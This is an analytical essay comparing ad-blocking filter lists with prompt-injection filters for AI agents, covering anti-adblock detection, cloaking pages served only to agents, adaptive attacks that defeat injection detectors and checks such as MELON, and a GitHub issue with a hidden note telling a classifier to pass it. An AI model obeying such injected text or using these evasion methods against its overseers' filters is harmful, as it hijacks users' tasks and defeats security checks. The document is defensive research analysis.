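EasyList and its companion list had a rule within 100 days for 82 percent of the scripts they detected, compared with 32 percent for Anti-Adblock Killer. These figures include general rules that existed before a site adopted the script. They exclude scripts the lists never detected, so the typical delay was probably longer. Anti-Adblock Killer covered far more sites, but its author stopped updating it in November 2016.

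Filter lists can find only the scripts that someone has written a rule for. Zhu and his co-authors avoided this limit by modifying the Chromium browser to record every "if" decision in a page's scripts and its outcome. They visited each site with and without a blocker and looked for decisions whose outcomes consistently differed between the two. On sites where they already knew the answer, this method found 87 percent of the anti-adblock scripts with no false positives.

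They then checked 1,000 of the roughly 3,050 flagged sites, and only 66 visibly reacted to the blocker. Many popular scripts reported the result of their check to a server, but the researchers couldn't always tell what a script did with it. Google Analytics was the most common source, on 614 sites, and they couldn't determine how it detected blockers or how it reacted. The 30.5 percent is therefore the share of sites with code that responds to a blocker, but far fewer sites try to stop people from using one.

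The 2019 study by Drazner and colleagues used Nano Defender, a successor to Anti-Adblock Killer. Their figure is higher than the one for the older list partly because they counted a site if any version of Nano Defender matched it on any day. EasyList's rules became less effective over the months of monitoring, but the researchers found no such decline for Nano Defender, though they had little data on rules more than 45 days old. They concluded that sites were not responding to the list's updates, which makes sense if few visitors used it.

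Later research also found that lists miss many anti-adblock scripts. In *ShadowBlock*, Zhu, Iqbal and colleagues (2019) tested two lists on 207 sites that visibly reacted to blockers, and the lists identified fewer than 30 percent of them. *Block the blocker* (2020) describes how to find such sites by training a model on how pages change when a blocker is on.

Detecting a blocker can also help a site track someone. Vekaria and colleagues' survey of web tracking includes extension fingerprinting, which uses a person's installed browser extensions to help identify them.

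### Why the blocker might win in the end

Storey, Reisman and colleagues (2017), in *The Future of Ad Blocking*, argued that people who block ads have a lasting advantage over the sites that try to stop them. They describe the contest between a user and a site as four possible states:

1. The user sees the ads.
2. The blocker removes the ads without the site noticing.
3. The site detects the blocker.
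4. The blocker disables both the ads and the detection script.

From state 2, a site can return to state 1 by disguising its ads, or move to state 3 by detecting the blocker. A user in state 3 can return to state 2 by hiding the blocker better, or move to state 4 by disabling the detection script. The site can then return to state 3 by disguising that script, but it cannot escalate further.

The argument depends on privilege, which is what the browser allows each piece of code to do. A browser extension can change a page and the values that the page's scripts read, but those scripts can't change or turn off the extension. If a script reads the height of a bait, the extension can return the height the bait would have without a blocker. Storey and his co-authors compare this to a rootkit, malicious software that hides by changing what the operating system reports.

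One ad blocker leaves ads in place and covers them with blank boxes. It replaces 40 browser functions so that the page's scripts can't find the boxes. In a test on 50 sites that detected ordinary blockers, none detected this one.

Another of their prototypes disabled the detection scripts instead and also worked on all 50 sites. But the sites used 40 different detection methods, so someone would have to keep writing new rules to recognize them. The researchers concluded that hiding the blocker was more promising.

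The main objection is that users don't fully control their browsers. The paper acknowledges that a browser company that earns money from advertising may refuse to support such an extension. To stay undetected, the blocker also has to let the browser request the ads, because a site's server can see which files the browser requests.

### What later tests found

Zhu, Hu and their co-authors tried two ways of defeating detection scripts. The first rewrote the relevant "if" statement so that the script always behaved as though there were no blocker. This method stopped the visible reaction on 352 of 428 sites (82 percent) and broke one site. It couldn't run as an ordinary Chrome extension, so users would have to install a separate program that changes pages before they reach the browser. The second method was an extension that gave scripts false answers, and it worked on all 15 sites tested.

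ShadowBlock works inside the browser, at a deeper level than an extension. It downloads the ads and runs their scripts, then hides the ads from the user while presenting an unchanged page to the page's scripts. None of the 207 sites that visibly reacted to ad blockers detected it. On the 1,000 most popular sites, it hid 98.3 percent of the visible ads, caused minor problems on fewer than 0.6 percent of sites, and loaded pages about as fast as Adblock Plus.

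These results support the claim that a blocker can avoid detection, at least by the scripts of that time. But advertising scripts still run when the blocker is hidden, so they can track the user or deliver malware. In a 2017 survey cited by Iqbal and his co-authors, 30 percent of users had installed a blocker mainly to avoid malware and 6 percent to protect their privacy. A hidden blocker would suit the 43 percent who mostly wanted fewer or less intrusive ads.

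More privilege also doesn't help a blocker recognize ads. Facebook wore out uBlock Origin's volunteers by disguising its ads, even though their extension could hide any part of the page. Storey and his co-authors treat recognizing ads as a separate contest, and argue that blockers can win it by looking for the visible labels that identify ads to people.

### Whether the argument applies to agents

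The software around an agent also has more privilege than the page. It can download the page and delete text from its own copy before the model reads it. The page's scripts can't access that copy, so they can't detect the deletion by measuring a bait. An injection filter therefore doesn't need a specially modified browser to avoid detection by those scripts.

Even a hidden filter has to decide which text is safe, which is the harder problem. Storey et al.'s stealth blocker relied on EasyList to identify ads. An injection filter needs an equivalent, and its privilege doesn't help it distinguish a malicious sentence from a harmless one.

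A person can use a page without seeing its ads, but an agent's model has to read the page to do its job. A sentence that gets past the filter can therefore change what the agent does, whereas a page's script can't give an ad blocker instructions.

A site might still detect an injection filter from the agent's behavior. It could put a phrase from a public filter list in the same sentence as a useful link, then watch whether agents open the link. If the filter removes the whole sentence, the agent never sees the link. An agent may ignore a link for other reasons, so one visit would prove little, but a pattern might become clear over many visits. Site owners already plant text to make bots identify themselves, so some have a reason to try this.

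### Pages that only agents see

Spammers have long used cloaking to show search engines a different page from the one people see. A person who clicked on the search result could notice that something was wrong, but Chen, Chen and Karray point out in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) that an agent's user usually doesn't get that chance.

*A Whole New World* (2025) explains how an attacker could use cloaking for prompt injection. A user asks an agent to research some products, and the agent visits the attacker's site. The server detects the agent and sends it a page with a hidden instruction, while people who visit the same address get a clean page. The instruction can also tell the agent to finish its original task, so the user gets the expected answer and suspects nothing.

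According to Chen and colleagues, a server can recognize an agent by:

- the name in its User-Agent, a line of text that identifies the software making a request
- its network address, which the server can compare with lists that AI companies publish
- technical details, such as its encryption settings and whether it runs JavaScript
- its behavior over time

A server may not be able to detect an agent by its name or network address if the agent runs inside a user's own browser, because both can be the same as the user's. The server would then have to rely on technical details or behavior.

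### How sites treat agents in practice

Chen and colleagues measured how often sites treat agents differently. Many pages change between visits, for instance because the ads rotate, so a simple comparison of two visits flagged 7.2 percent of sites by chance. To correct for this, the researchers visited each page as Chrome at the start and end of a test, and as various AI agents and other programs in between. They added a third Chrome visit at a random point to measure false alarms. The method kept false alarms below 1 percent and found 97 percent of the differences the researchers had planted to test it.

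Researchers visited the 10,000 most popular sites under different browser and bot names, changing only the name. As ChatGPT-User, they received the same page as Chrome on 74 percent of sites, an altered page on 5 percent and a refusal on 21 percent. Sites refused them 0.5 percent of the time as Firefox and 5.7 percent as an unknown bot. Because only the name changed, the refusals were a reaction to the name. A few intermediary companies that handle traffic for many sites were responsible for most of the refusals.

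Text written only for agents was rare. An altered page can be a shorter version or one the server prepared for programs that don't run JavaScript. The paper also cites reports from 2026 of cloaking in which sites showed sponsored text, decoy pages or a defamatory biography only to AI systems. Khodayari and colleagues describe cloaking to hide content from agents as recent and not yet widespread.

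This is only weak evidence about attackers, who may avoid popular sites. The researchers also made most of their requests from their own IP addresses, which weren't on the AI companies' published lists, so a server that checked the address would have recognized the requests as imitations.

Some sites, or the companies that handle their traffic, seem to check whether an agent is genuine. Anthropic's real Claude fetcher received 77 percent of the tested pages that had refused the researchers' imitation of it. An attacker could use the same check to send an injection only to genuine agents, and most of the study's visits would not receive it. The web census by Khodayari and colleagues has a similar gap because it recorded only the version of each page that a crawler received.

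### How cloaking affects a filter list

Cloaking makes a filter list harder to repair. If someone reports a cloaked page, a maintainer who opens it in a browser sees nothing wrong and may reject the report. Each failed attempt to reproduce the injection delays the repair further. Cloaking doesn't help the injection get past the filter, because the filter reads the same version of the page as the agent.

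With the agent logs described earlier, the maintainer could write a rule from the saved text without reproducing the visit.

The agent's software could also visit a page twice, once as an agent and once as an ordinary browser, and treat any difference as suspicious. On its own, this would produce too many false alarms. If 5 percent of pages differed and one page in 124,000 contained an injection, the rate in the web census, there would be about 6,200 pages that differed for each injected one, even if every injection were cloaked. A more practical filter would examine only the text added for the agent. The second visit would also have to look convincingly human, or the server could send the injection both times.

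An agent could try to avoid cloaking by posing as an ordinary browser, much as a stealth ad blocker hides from the page. Chen and colleagues found that most refusals disappeared when the visitor used a browser's name. But a server can still check the agent's address, technical details and behavior. The disguise also prevents honest sites from telling who is visiting.

Chen and colleagues favor the opposite approach, in which agents prove who they are so that sites can safely let them in. Sites would refuse honest agents less often, but attackers could also reliably identify agents to target.

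### What a public list tells attackers

Detection scripts already use names from public ad-blocking lists. Taboola, an advertising company, used baits called `banner_ad` and `sponsored_ad`, both of which EasyList blocks. Outbrain, another advertising company, used baits with names such as `ADBox`, and its script stopped reporting a blocker when Zhu and colleagues removed the rules for those names.

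Attackers can test their text against a public list and revise it without the list's maintainers seeing the failed drafts. Drazner and his co-authors checked saved web pages against each day's list in much the same way. They used Adblock Plus' open-source matching software, so they didn't need to run a blocker in a browser.

An attacker can also keep checking the list for new rules. Suppose they rewrite the text as soon as a rule matches it. The time between variants, *r*, then equals the repair delay, *d*, so the coverage formula gives:

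coverage = 1 − *d*/*d* = 0

The list never covers that attacker's text, however quickly the maintainers work. Faster repairs still force the attacker to rewrite it more often, about 36 times a year if repairs take ten days and 365 times if they take one day. That would be a burden for a person working by hand but not for someone using a language model.

Most people who copied a template may never go to this trouble, at least while few agents use the list, just as sites seem to have ignored Nano Defender's updates.

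If the list were secret, an attacker would have to test drafts on a working agent, which is slower and leaves records that the agent's provider could examine. Anyone who can open an account with the provider could still run these tests. Secrecy would also prevent studies like the one by Iqbal and his co-authors, who needed public access to old versions of the lists to measure how late the anti-adblock rules arrived.

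## Trained detectors in place of hand-written rules

A trained detector has no published rules for an attacker to read. Because it learns from labeled examples, it may also recognize items that nobody has reported yet. Researchers have built some detectors that identify ads by the visual cues people use, and others that examine the page's structure. Detectors for injected text also learn from labeled examples.

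### Recognizing ads by how they look

Storey and colleagues proposed perceptual ad blocking, in which the blocker uses only what a person can see and ignores addresses and page code. American and European rules require advertisers to make their ads recognizable. The industry's own rules also put a small icon, AdChoices, on most ads that draw on a person's browsing history. Moving an ad to a new address would not get it past a blocker that looks for the icon. Storey and colleagues argued that the industry would have to approve a new labeling standard to evade such a blocker.

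The blocker can't just keep a list of icons, because the AdChoices logo comes in many versions. In *AdVersarial*, Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues (2018) found that a list of 12 exact images missed 33 of the 41 AdChoices logos on ten news sites. A method that compares rough fingerprints of images missed only 3.

Later projects trained neural networks to recognize the ads themselves. Percival classifies each image as the browser draws the page. Sentinel, from the company behind Adblock Plus, searches a screenshot of the whole page for ads. Facebook's trick of hiding extra letters in the word "Sponsored" would not affect either, because the extra letters never appear on the screen.

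### How visual detectors fail

Tramèr and colleagues tested seven visual detectors, including Percival's. One of them, Sentinel, had not been released, so they trained their own version on screenshots of news sites. On ordinary pages, their version found 24 of 30 ads and raised two false alarms. Percival's network found 30 of 33 large ads but flagged 2 of 7 harmless frames.

The researchers then altered ads, logos and pages in ways that people would not notice. The alterations defeated every detector, succeeding 100 percent of the time in almost every test and 95 percent in the remaining one. In one test, a nearly transparent pattern laid over the page hid every ad from the detector in 20 screenshots from ten news sites. Any site could use the same pattern, so evasion would not require new work for each page.

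Altered icons undermine the argument from labeling rules. They are still clear to people, so the advertiser has met its obligations, but the detector no longer recognizes them.

Opponents can also exploit false alarms. A harmless page footer triggered the detector on 19 of 20 pages, which would let a site discover that a visitor is using the blocker. The researchers also showed how one Facebook user could post an image that made the detector hide another user's post, because the detector uses the whole screenshot to locate ads. Filter rules can also hide the wrong thing, but an editor can find the faulty rule and delete it.

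Tramèr and his co-authors consider the ad blocker's position close to the worst possible for a visual detector. The blocker runs on users' devices, so an advertiser can take a copy and test altered ads against it for as long as necessary. The blocker also has to judge each page almost immediately, and their page-level detector already took about two-thirds of a second per screenshot on a desktop processor.

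Advertisers can defeat an ad-detecting program with a slightly altered logo because they can test the logo against the actual blocker. Designers of CAPTCHAs, the distorted-letter tests that websites use to keep bots out, can't test them against the programs that attackers will use, so programs can often read the letters.

The usual remedies don't help much. Retraining the detector on altered ads takes far more work than altering the ads again. If its code is hidden, attackers can still see its answers, which are enough to guide an attack. Using several detectors is also weak protection, since some logos altered to fool one method also fooled another. Even a reliable test for altered images wouldn't settle whether to block them, because sites can alter harmless content too.

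Attackers can also tamper with a detector's training data. Sentinel collected screenshots from volunteers, so an advertiser could have submitted misleading ones. Someone could propose a bad rule to EasyList too, but its editors can read the rule before they accept it.

### Classifiers that look at page structure

Other detectors examine the relationships between a page's parts. *AdGraph* (Iqbal, Snyder and colleagues, 2018) modified the Chromium browser to record which script added each element and what caused each request. Its classifier turns this record into 64 measurements, such as how many scripts have changed an element and whether an address contains an advertising word, and then takes a vote among 100 decision trees.

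AdGraph's training labels came from applying eight filter lists to the homepages of about 9,000 popular sites. AdGraph agreed with the lists on 95.3 percent of 540,341 items. It caught 86.6 percent of what the lists blocked, and the lists also blocked 89.1 percent of what it blocked. Iqbal and colleagues checked a sample of the disagreements by hand and found that the lists were sometimes wrong, so AdGraph's true accuracy is probably a little higher than 95.3 percent. It noticeably damaged 15 percent of the sites they examined, compared with 11.4 percent for filter lists, though it caused slightly fewer serious failures.

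AdGraph could therefore reproduce much of the volunteers' work and find some of their mistakes, but it needed that work to learn from.

AdGraph had also learned some of the filter lists' weaknesses. In *WebGraph*, Siby, Iqbal and colleagues (2021) rebuilt AdGraph and simulated a tracking company that changed its addresses at random. Only 8.7 percent of the changed addresses escaped detection, but 96.6 percent escaped when the visited site gave the tracker one of its subdomains. AdGraph's three most informative measurements were the length of the address and two that depended on whether the address belonged to the visited site. First-party serving therefore defeated AdGraph for much the same reason that it defeats rules based on domains.

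Siby and her co-authors then built WebGraph, which classifies code by what it does, without using addresses. A tracker has to store an identifier in the browser and usually shares it with other companies, whatever address it uses. The simulated tracker's success rate fell to around 8 percent, even with the site's help. Rearranging the page's structure also helped little, and sometimes caused WebGraph to block the tracker's other files.

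WebGraph was less accurate without the measurements based on content such as addresses. Its agreement with the filter lists fell from 94.3 to 86.9 percent, and about one in five of the items it flagged were not on the lists. The researchers intended it for maintaining filter lists, where an editor could check its suggestions before they reached users. It could process 10,000 sites in about 17 hours on seven machines, fast enough for daily updates.

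Siby and colleagues ran these attacks on their own system, so an outside team might find better ones. Still, a detector does seem harder to evade if it relies on something its target needs to do.

### Detectors of injected text

Many injection detectors are small language models trained on harmless text and known attacks. They depend on past attacks much as AdGraph depended on filter lists, so testing them on similar attacks is a poor measure of how well they will handle new ones. An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defense, is a fairer test.

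*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) tested 12 published defenses against adaptive attacks. The original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded against most of these defenses, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12.

Four of the 12 were stand-alone detectors. The researchers tested them on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent carries out simulated office and travel tasks. They compared the benchmark's fixed attack text with texts that their software revised in response to the results, for up to 800 attempts. The table shows how often the attacks worked on agents running Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Mini. The last column shows the share of ordinary tasks that the Gemini agent completed.

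| Detector | Fixed attack, Gemini | Adaptive attack, Gemini | Adaptive attack, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |

PIGuard stopped every fixed attack but only 29 percent of the adaptive ones. It also nearly halved the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed. PromptGuard stopped almost no attacks, though it barely interfered with ordinary work.

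The detectors did slow the attacks down. Against Gemini, the median successful attack took 13 attempts without a detector and 46 with PIGuard. A program can easily make the extra attempts, though a person might find them tedious.

Many of the successful injections looked like routine workplace notes and did not openly contradict the user's request. A detector strict enough to flag them would also flag many real notes, because it classifies text without its context.

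The attacking software could see each detector's verdict and confidence score, which a real attacker might not be able to see. But an attacker can run a copy of any detector whose developers have published the model. The researchers also held a competition with more than 500 participants, who did not know whether a defense was in place. In the 29 scenarios that both people and the software attempted, at least one person succeeded in every one, while the software succeeded in 69 percent.

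Combining detectors did not solve the problem, but Nasr and colleagues still consider them useful against unsophisticated attacks, which make up most of the injections found so far.

### Detecting an injection by its effect

An injection has to influence a model, just as a tracker has to store an identifier. Two of the other defenses in the study try to use this requirement, so they are the closest counterparts to WebGraph.

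Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret word and ignore the suspicious text that follows. If the model doesn't repeat the word, the text has probably redirected it. The adaptive attacks got past this check in every case by redefining the task instead of openly replacing it.

MELON runs the agent twice. In the second run, it replaces the user's request with a request to summarize what the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from the injected text, not the user. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent's model, attacks succeeded 76 percent of the time when designed without knowledge of MELON and 95 percent of the time when designed with it. Some of the latter succeeded by behaving differently in the two runs.

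WebGraph may have held up better than MELON because a tracker has to collect identifiers to do its job, whereas an injection can stay inactive during a test and still work in the real run. The comparison is uneven, though, because outside researchers attacked MELON, while only WebGraph's own developers tested it against attacks.

### How much depends on the model

In these tests, the choice of model often mattered more than the choice of detector. GPT-5 Mini resisted every fixed attack without any detector, and adaptive attacks succeeded less often against it than against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers expected a larger budget to raise the adaptive attacks' success rate.

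In the competition's test of the Protect AI detector, the share of successful submissions against GPT-5 rounded to zero with or without the detector. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash in its reasoning mode, 12.8 percent of submissions succeeded without the detector and 32.5 percent succeeded with it. Participants differed in skill and effort from one challenge to the next, so the increase doesn't show that the detector helped attackers.

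Newer models appear to resist known attacks well. In the 2026 replay by Nakibly and Babo, described earlier, four of five models followed none of the 43 attacks from GitHub. However, those attacks were fixed, and a model that resists fixed attacks can still be vulnerable to adaptive ones. The attack success rate against GPT-5 Mini was 0 percent for fixed attacks and 75 percent for adaptive ones.

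### Why most alarms would be false

Even without an opponent, injected text is harder to detect than ads because it is so rare. Suppose a detector has 90 percent recall, meaning that it flags 90 percent of unwanted items, and also flags 0.1 percent of harmless ones. The share of its alarms that are correct is:

correct share = *p* × *r* / (*p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

Here *p* is the share of items that are unwanted, *r* is the recall and *f* is the false-alarm rate. The table applies the formula to the web census by Khodayari and colleagues, which found 9,676 injected pages among 1.2 billion, and to a million page items, 20 percent of them ads. The 20 percent share is realistic, since 19.4 percent of the items in AdGraph's data were ads or trackers.

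| | Injected pages | Ads |
|---|---|---|
| Items checked | 1.2 billion | 1 million |
| Unwanted items | 9,676 | 200,000 |
| Correct alarms | 8,708 | 180,000 |
| False alarms | about 1,200,000 | 800 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 0.7% | 99.6% |

The same detector's alarms are almost always correct for ads, but for injections it raises about 138 false alarms for each real one. At the census's rate of injections, a detector with AdGraph's actual error rates would be correct in only about one alarm in 3,700.

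The census missed injections that used none of its search phrases, so the true rate is higher. Even with ten times as many injected pages, only about 7 percent of the alarms would be correct. For half of the alarms to be correct at the measured rate, the detector could flag at most about seven harmless pages per million.

An agent that reads 50 pages for a task would encounter at least one false alarm in about 5 percent of tasks. The harm depends on what the filter does after an alarm. The user may lose nothing if it removes one unimportant sentence, but if it stops the task and asks for permission to continue, the user will learn that the warnings are usually wrong.

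A simple rule can reduce the problem by choosing which pages the detector checks. Khodayari and his co-authors considered trained detectors too expensive to run on 1.2 billion pages, so they searched for phrases first. The search matched 20,350 pages in Common Crawl, and 48 percent of those contained a real injection. On a set like that, the detector in the example would be right more than 99 percent of the time if its error rates stayed the same.

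They would probably change, because tutorials and articles that quote attacks are especially easy to mistake for injections. A filter list used this way saves computing time and prevents many false alarms, but limits coverage to what its rules can find.

### A language model's errors on GitHub

In Nakibly and Babo's GitHub census, two recent OpenAI models sorted the 4.9 million items with hidden text before the hand review described earlier. The first, gpt-5.6-luna, was told to include anything doubtful and flagged 34,448 items. The stronger gpt-5.6-terra kept 13,141 of those, and removing text that came from projects' standard forms left 5,251.

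The models had labeled 1,019 of these items as attacks. Only 32 were:

| What the hand review found | Items labeled as attacks |
|---|---|
| Attack | 32 |
| Nothing that counted as a finding | 830 |
| A project's notes to its own agents | 101 |
| Text steering what an AI writes | 48 |
| Restrictions on agents | 8 |

The stronger model labeled another 11 real attacks as text that steers what an AI writes, and only the hand review identified them as attacks. The models therefore labeled 32 of the 43 known attacks correctly, or 74 percent. Their true recall may be lower, because the researchers did not review the items the models discarded.

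Although 97 percent of the attack labels were wrong, the 987 false labels amount to only about 0.02 percent of the items with hidden text, a fifth of the rate in the worked example. That count leaves out any errors among the standard forms. Only one in 114,000 of the items with hidden text was an attack, so even this low error rate produced about 30 false labels for each correct one.

Some of the errors occurred because the models saw an item's title and hidden text, but not its visible body or the author's history. An instruction to skip a check may be a project's normal message to its own agent or an outsider's attack. The human reviewers could look at the project, and in some cases its code, to find out which.

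The researchers used a different model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to screen projects' introductory pages, again instructing it to include doubtful cases. Of the 1,864 repositories it flagged, 94 percent contained nothing aimed at agents. Many had only automatic notices telling people not to edit a file.

People corrected these errors in the census, but an agent's filter would have to act on such labels unchecked.

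### When the text addresses the filter

A language model used as a filter has to read the text it judges, and that text can contain instructions for the filter. In one of the GitHub attacks, an issue for Microsoft's agent-framework project contained a hidden note to the classifier that decides which issues the project's agents may handle. The note told the classifier to let the issue through, claiming that someone had already reviewed it.

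To guard against such text in their screening, Nakibly and Babo enclosed the hidden text in markers, removed any imitation markers from it, and told the models never to follow it. These measures make an attack harder but, as with an agent, don't guarantee that the models will ignore the text.

A phrase rule can't follow instructions, and a small classifier that returns only a score can be fooled but not given a new task. A filter that rewrites the page, as DataFilter does, could do more damage if injected text took control of it. It could leave the attack in place or add new instructions, and the agent would receive either as text that had already passed a security check.

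## Who maintains the lists, who pays and who controls the browser

Detectors such as AdGraph learned from filter lists that volunteers wrote by hand, so even automated ad blocking depends on those volunteers. EasyList has only four current authors, who go by Fanboy, MonztA, Khrin and Yuki2718, according to its website. They also maintain EasyPrivacy and separate lists that remove cookie notices, social media buttons and other annoyances.

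### A few editors for millions of devices

Snyder and colleagues counted 93,858 changes to EasyList over nine years. The five most active contributors made 72,149 of them (76.87 percent), which is about four a day each if all five worked throughout the period. More than 6,000 people had registered on the list's forum, where they could report ads and propose rules, but only a few decided what to add.

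Alrizah and colleagues reported that more than 173 million devices used EasyList in January 2019, and they counted 27 editors over roughly nine years. A few editors can serve that many devices because they write each rule once and every subscriber's blocker downloads a copy. Their workload depends mostly on how often ads change and how many sites break. A new subscriber adds very little work and may help by reporting ads that nobody else has seen.

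Each copy of a list costs almost nothing to deliver, but the total can be more than volunteers can afford. In October 2022, EasyList's traffic rose from a couple of terabytes a day to 10 or 20 times that, according to AdGuard's *EasyList is in trouble and so are many ad blockers*. The likely cause was a few Android browsers, popular in India, that downloaded the list every time they started. Cloudflare, which delivered the file, slowed every request for it, and many blockers couldn't update. EasyList couldn't afford Cloudflare's plan for large customers. TechRadar's *Your adblocker could be facing a potentially big traffic problem* reported that Cloudflare had also told the volunteers they were breaking its terms of service. Cloudflare later resolved the overload anyway.

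Frequent updates add to this cost. Andrey Meshkov of AdGuard told Cloudflare that blockers need new rules as quickly as possible, and that sending updates so quickly and often uses a lot of bandwidth. An injection list would need even faster updates. If agents checked for new rules every hour instead of every day, the server would answer 24 times as many requests, although each response could be small if it contained only the latest changes.

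### Advertisers that pay to get through

Adblock Plus makes money by letting some ads through. In 2011 its maker, eyeo, started the Acceptable Ads program, a list of exception rules for ads that meet certain criteria, such as having a clear label and no animation or sound. The list is on by default, and users can turn it off.

*Measuring the Impact and Perception of Acceptable Advertisements* (Walls, Kilmer and colleagues, 2015) tracks the growth of the Acceptable Ads list from 9 rules in 2011 to 5,936 in April 2015. By then, at least one of its rules matched something on 59 percent of the 5,000 most popular sites. Google's entry added 1,262 rules in one day. Google, Microsoft and Amazon paid undisclosed amounts to join.

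A company applied to eyeo to join the program, and eyeo checked its ads against the criteria. The two then signed a private agreement, which might include a fee. Eyeo asked forum users for comments only after adding the exception rule. Unconfirmed reports put the fee at up to 30 percent of the revenue the advertiser recovered. Some publishers called this extortion, but German courts upheld both ad blocking and charging for exceptions (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, 2026, *Agentic AI*).

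The program is now much larger. eyeo's *Ad-blocking report 2026* (2026) puts it at more than 400 million users, out of an estimated 1.1 billion people who block ads. According to the Acceptable Ads website, only large companies pay, about 90 percent of participants join for free, and nobody can pay to avoid the criteria. A committee that eyeo describes as independent is responsible for the criteria, and eyeo enforces them. BetaNews' *Adblock Plus updates Acceptable Ads and reveals how it makes money* reports that eyeo has named the fees as its main source of revenue.

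This arrangement gives eyeo a reason to block ads well, since no advertiser would pay to pass a filter it could evade for free. It also gives eyeo a reason to keep users from turning the exceptions off. The 2026 report says that 96 percent of users have them enabled, although its notes on method give the opt-out rate as 6 percent. Either figure is weak evidence that people like the ads, because many users probably never look at the setting. Walls and colleagues asked 305 people to rate 15 "acceptable" ads. The participants disagreed about many of the ads but agreed in disliking those that were hard to tell apart from the page's content.

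Other companies fund blocking in different ways. AdGuard sells some of its products to users, so it has to block enough ads to make them worth buying. Brave's browser has a built-in blocker that uses the community's lists, which gives people a reason to choose it over Chrome. Both companies gain from better lists. The EasyList study by Snyder and colleagues had three authors, two of whom worked for Brave.

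### Who decides what counts as an ad

EasyList's editors decide what to block using unwritten rules of thumb, according to Snyder and colleagues. A site owner who disagrees with a decision has to persuade the editors to change it.

Dozens of visitors to Autotrader UK, a site for buying cars, complained that they couldn't see dealers' listings. Digiday's *‘Just four dudes’* describes how the site's staff traced the problem to EasyList. Sites can often fix such errors themselves by renaming a piece of code that contains a word like "advert", but Autotrader would have had to change hundreds of thousands of pages, so it appealed on EasyList's message board. One of the list's editors made it clear that he would rather the company changed its pages than write an exception himself. The dispute took nearly a week to settle, though editors often make small fixes within hours.

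Within about six months, EasyList's changes had also broken the buy buttons on a shopping site, the video player on Animal Planet's site and the navigation on Fandom. Marty Kratky-Katz, who founded Blockthrough, complained to Digiday that nobody had elected the editors and that "they're just four dudes". His company earned money by helping publishers show Acceptable Ads, and eyeo bought it in 2022. He also thought that anyone who supports ad blocking should accept some wrongly blocked content.

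The advertising industry has a more formal process, but it isn't obviously fairer. The Coalition for Better Ads, which Google co-founded with trade groups and publishers, publishes standards for which ads are unacceptable. Chrome blocks ads on sites that fail those standards, and Alrizah and colleagues note that it does so using address patterns derived from EasyList, which volunteers maintain. Gamba and colleagues point out that neither consumer groups nor the people who write filter lists have formal representation in the Coalition, and that it has no independent review. AdExchanger reported on plans to charge larger publishers an annual fee, and expected them to resent paying for due process.

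A website can appeal to EasyList publicly and for free, and it can read the exact rule that affects it. Anyone who dislikes the editors' decisions can copy the list and maintain their own version.

### What an injection list would block

An injection list would need a policy on text that isn't a clear attack. Many of the injections in the web census were notices telling AI systems not to reuse personal information or copyrighted work. Such a notice is an instruction that serves the page's author, so it fits the definition of an injection. But if the filter deletes it, the publisher's terms don't reach the agent, and some users would want their agent to respect those terms.

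A filter could take the notice out of the page text and pass it to the agent's software as a labeled statement of the publisher's terms. The software could then follow whatever policy the user or the agent's maker had chosen. An instruction to the model to produce endless random text is an easier case. The list should block it because it would ruin the task of an ordinary user who asked for a summary, even though the publisher may have good reasons to be angry with AI companies.

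Promotional text is harder to classify. A shopper's agent needs to read a manufacturer's claim that its washing machine is quiet, but a hidden sentence telling the agent to recommend that machine is an attempt to control the answer. A list could block instructions and allow descriptions, but people would soon write hidden descriptions instead, as some job applicants already do in their resumes. Checking whether a human visitor can see the text would catch some of these descriptions.

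A note that a project leaves for its own agents can be useful to them and irrelevant or harmful to a visitor's agent. A rule that goes to every subscriber applies to both, so the software would need a local exception for agents that the project itself runs.

EasyList's maintainers handle similar disagreements by keeping separate lists, so people can block ads without also blocking cookie notices. An injection list could have a core part against theft, unauthorized payments and hijacked tasks, with optional parts for promotion and publishers' notices. Arguments over the optional parts wouldn't delay fixes to the core. The figures for Acceptable Ads suggest that most people would still use whatever the agent's maker turned on by default, so the maker would in effect decide for them.

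A wrongly blocked site would also have more trouble appealing than Autotrader did. Autotrader's visitors could see that the listings were missing, but when a filter removes text from an agent's copy of a shop's page, the owner may notice only a drop in orders. The owner can search a public list for rules that match the page, but a private detector offers no rules to read, and the owner may not know whom to contact.

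### How Chrome limited what blockers can do

Even a well-run list depends on software that can apply it. For most ad blockers, the browser's maker decides what that software may do.

Under Manifest V2, the second version of Chrome's rules for extensions, a blocker could run its own code on each request and decide whether to stop it. Manifest V3, which Google announced in November 2018, requires the blocker to give Chrome its rules in advance, and Chrome does the matching. It also bars extensions from running code downloaded from a server. So if a blocker needs a new kind of small program to deal with a difficult site, its developers have to add the program to the extension and submit the new version to Google's store for review.

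*Privacy vs. Profit* (Lukic and Papadopoulos, 2026) gives the limit as 30,000 rules for one extension and 330,000 for all the extensions in a browser. EasyList had about 40,000 network and exception rules in 2019. Google started with a lower limit and raised it after talking to the makers of ad blockers.

Google's stated reasons for Manifest V3 are security, privacy and speed. A malicious extension could use the old functions to read everything a person does online. Critics suspect that Google wanted weaker ad blockers because it depends on advertising revenue. The security argument has some merit, but the new rules don't stop every malicious extension. *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions* (2025) describes attackers who adapted to Manifest V3 and continued to steal data and redirect users.

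To test the effect on blocking, Lukic and Papadopoulos compared the old and new versions of Adblock Plus, AdGuard, Stands and uBlock Origin. Starting in May 2025, they opened the homepages of 924 popular sites that carry ads, five times each, with all the versions running side by side. The new versions blocked about as many ads as the old ones, with no statistically significant difference, and about 1.8 more trackers per site on average. The main drawback was cosmetic. In about a fifth of 100 pairs of screenshots, the new versions left empty boxes where ads had been, which the old ones never did.

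This result makes sense because a few of EasyList's rules do most of the blocking, so a blocker can drop many of the others without letting more ads through.

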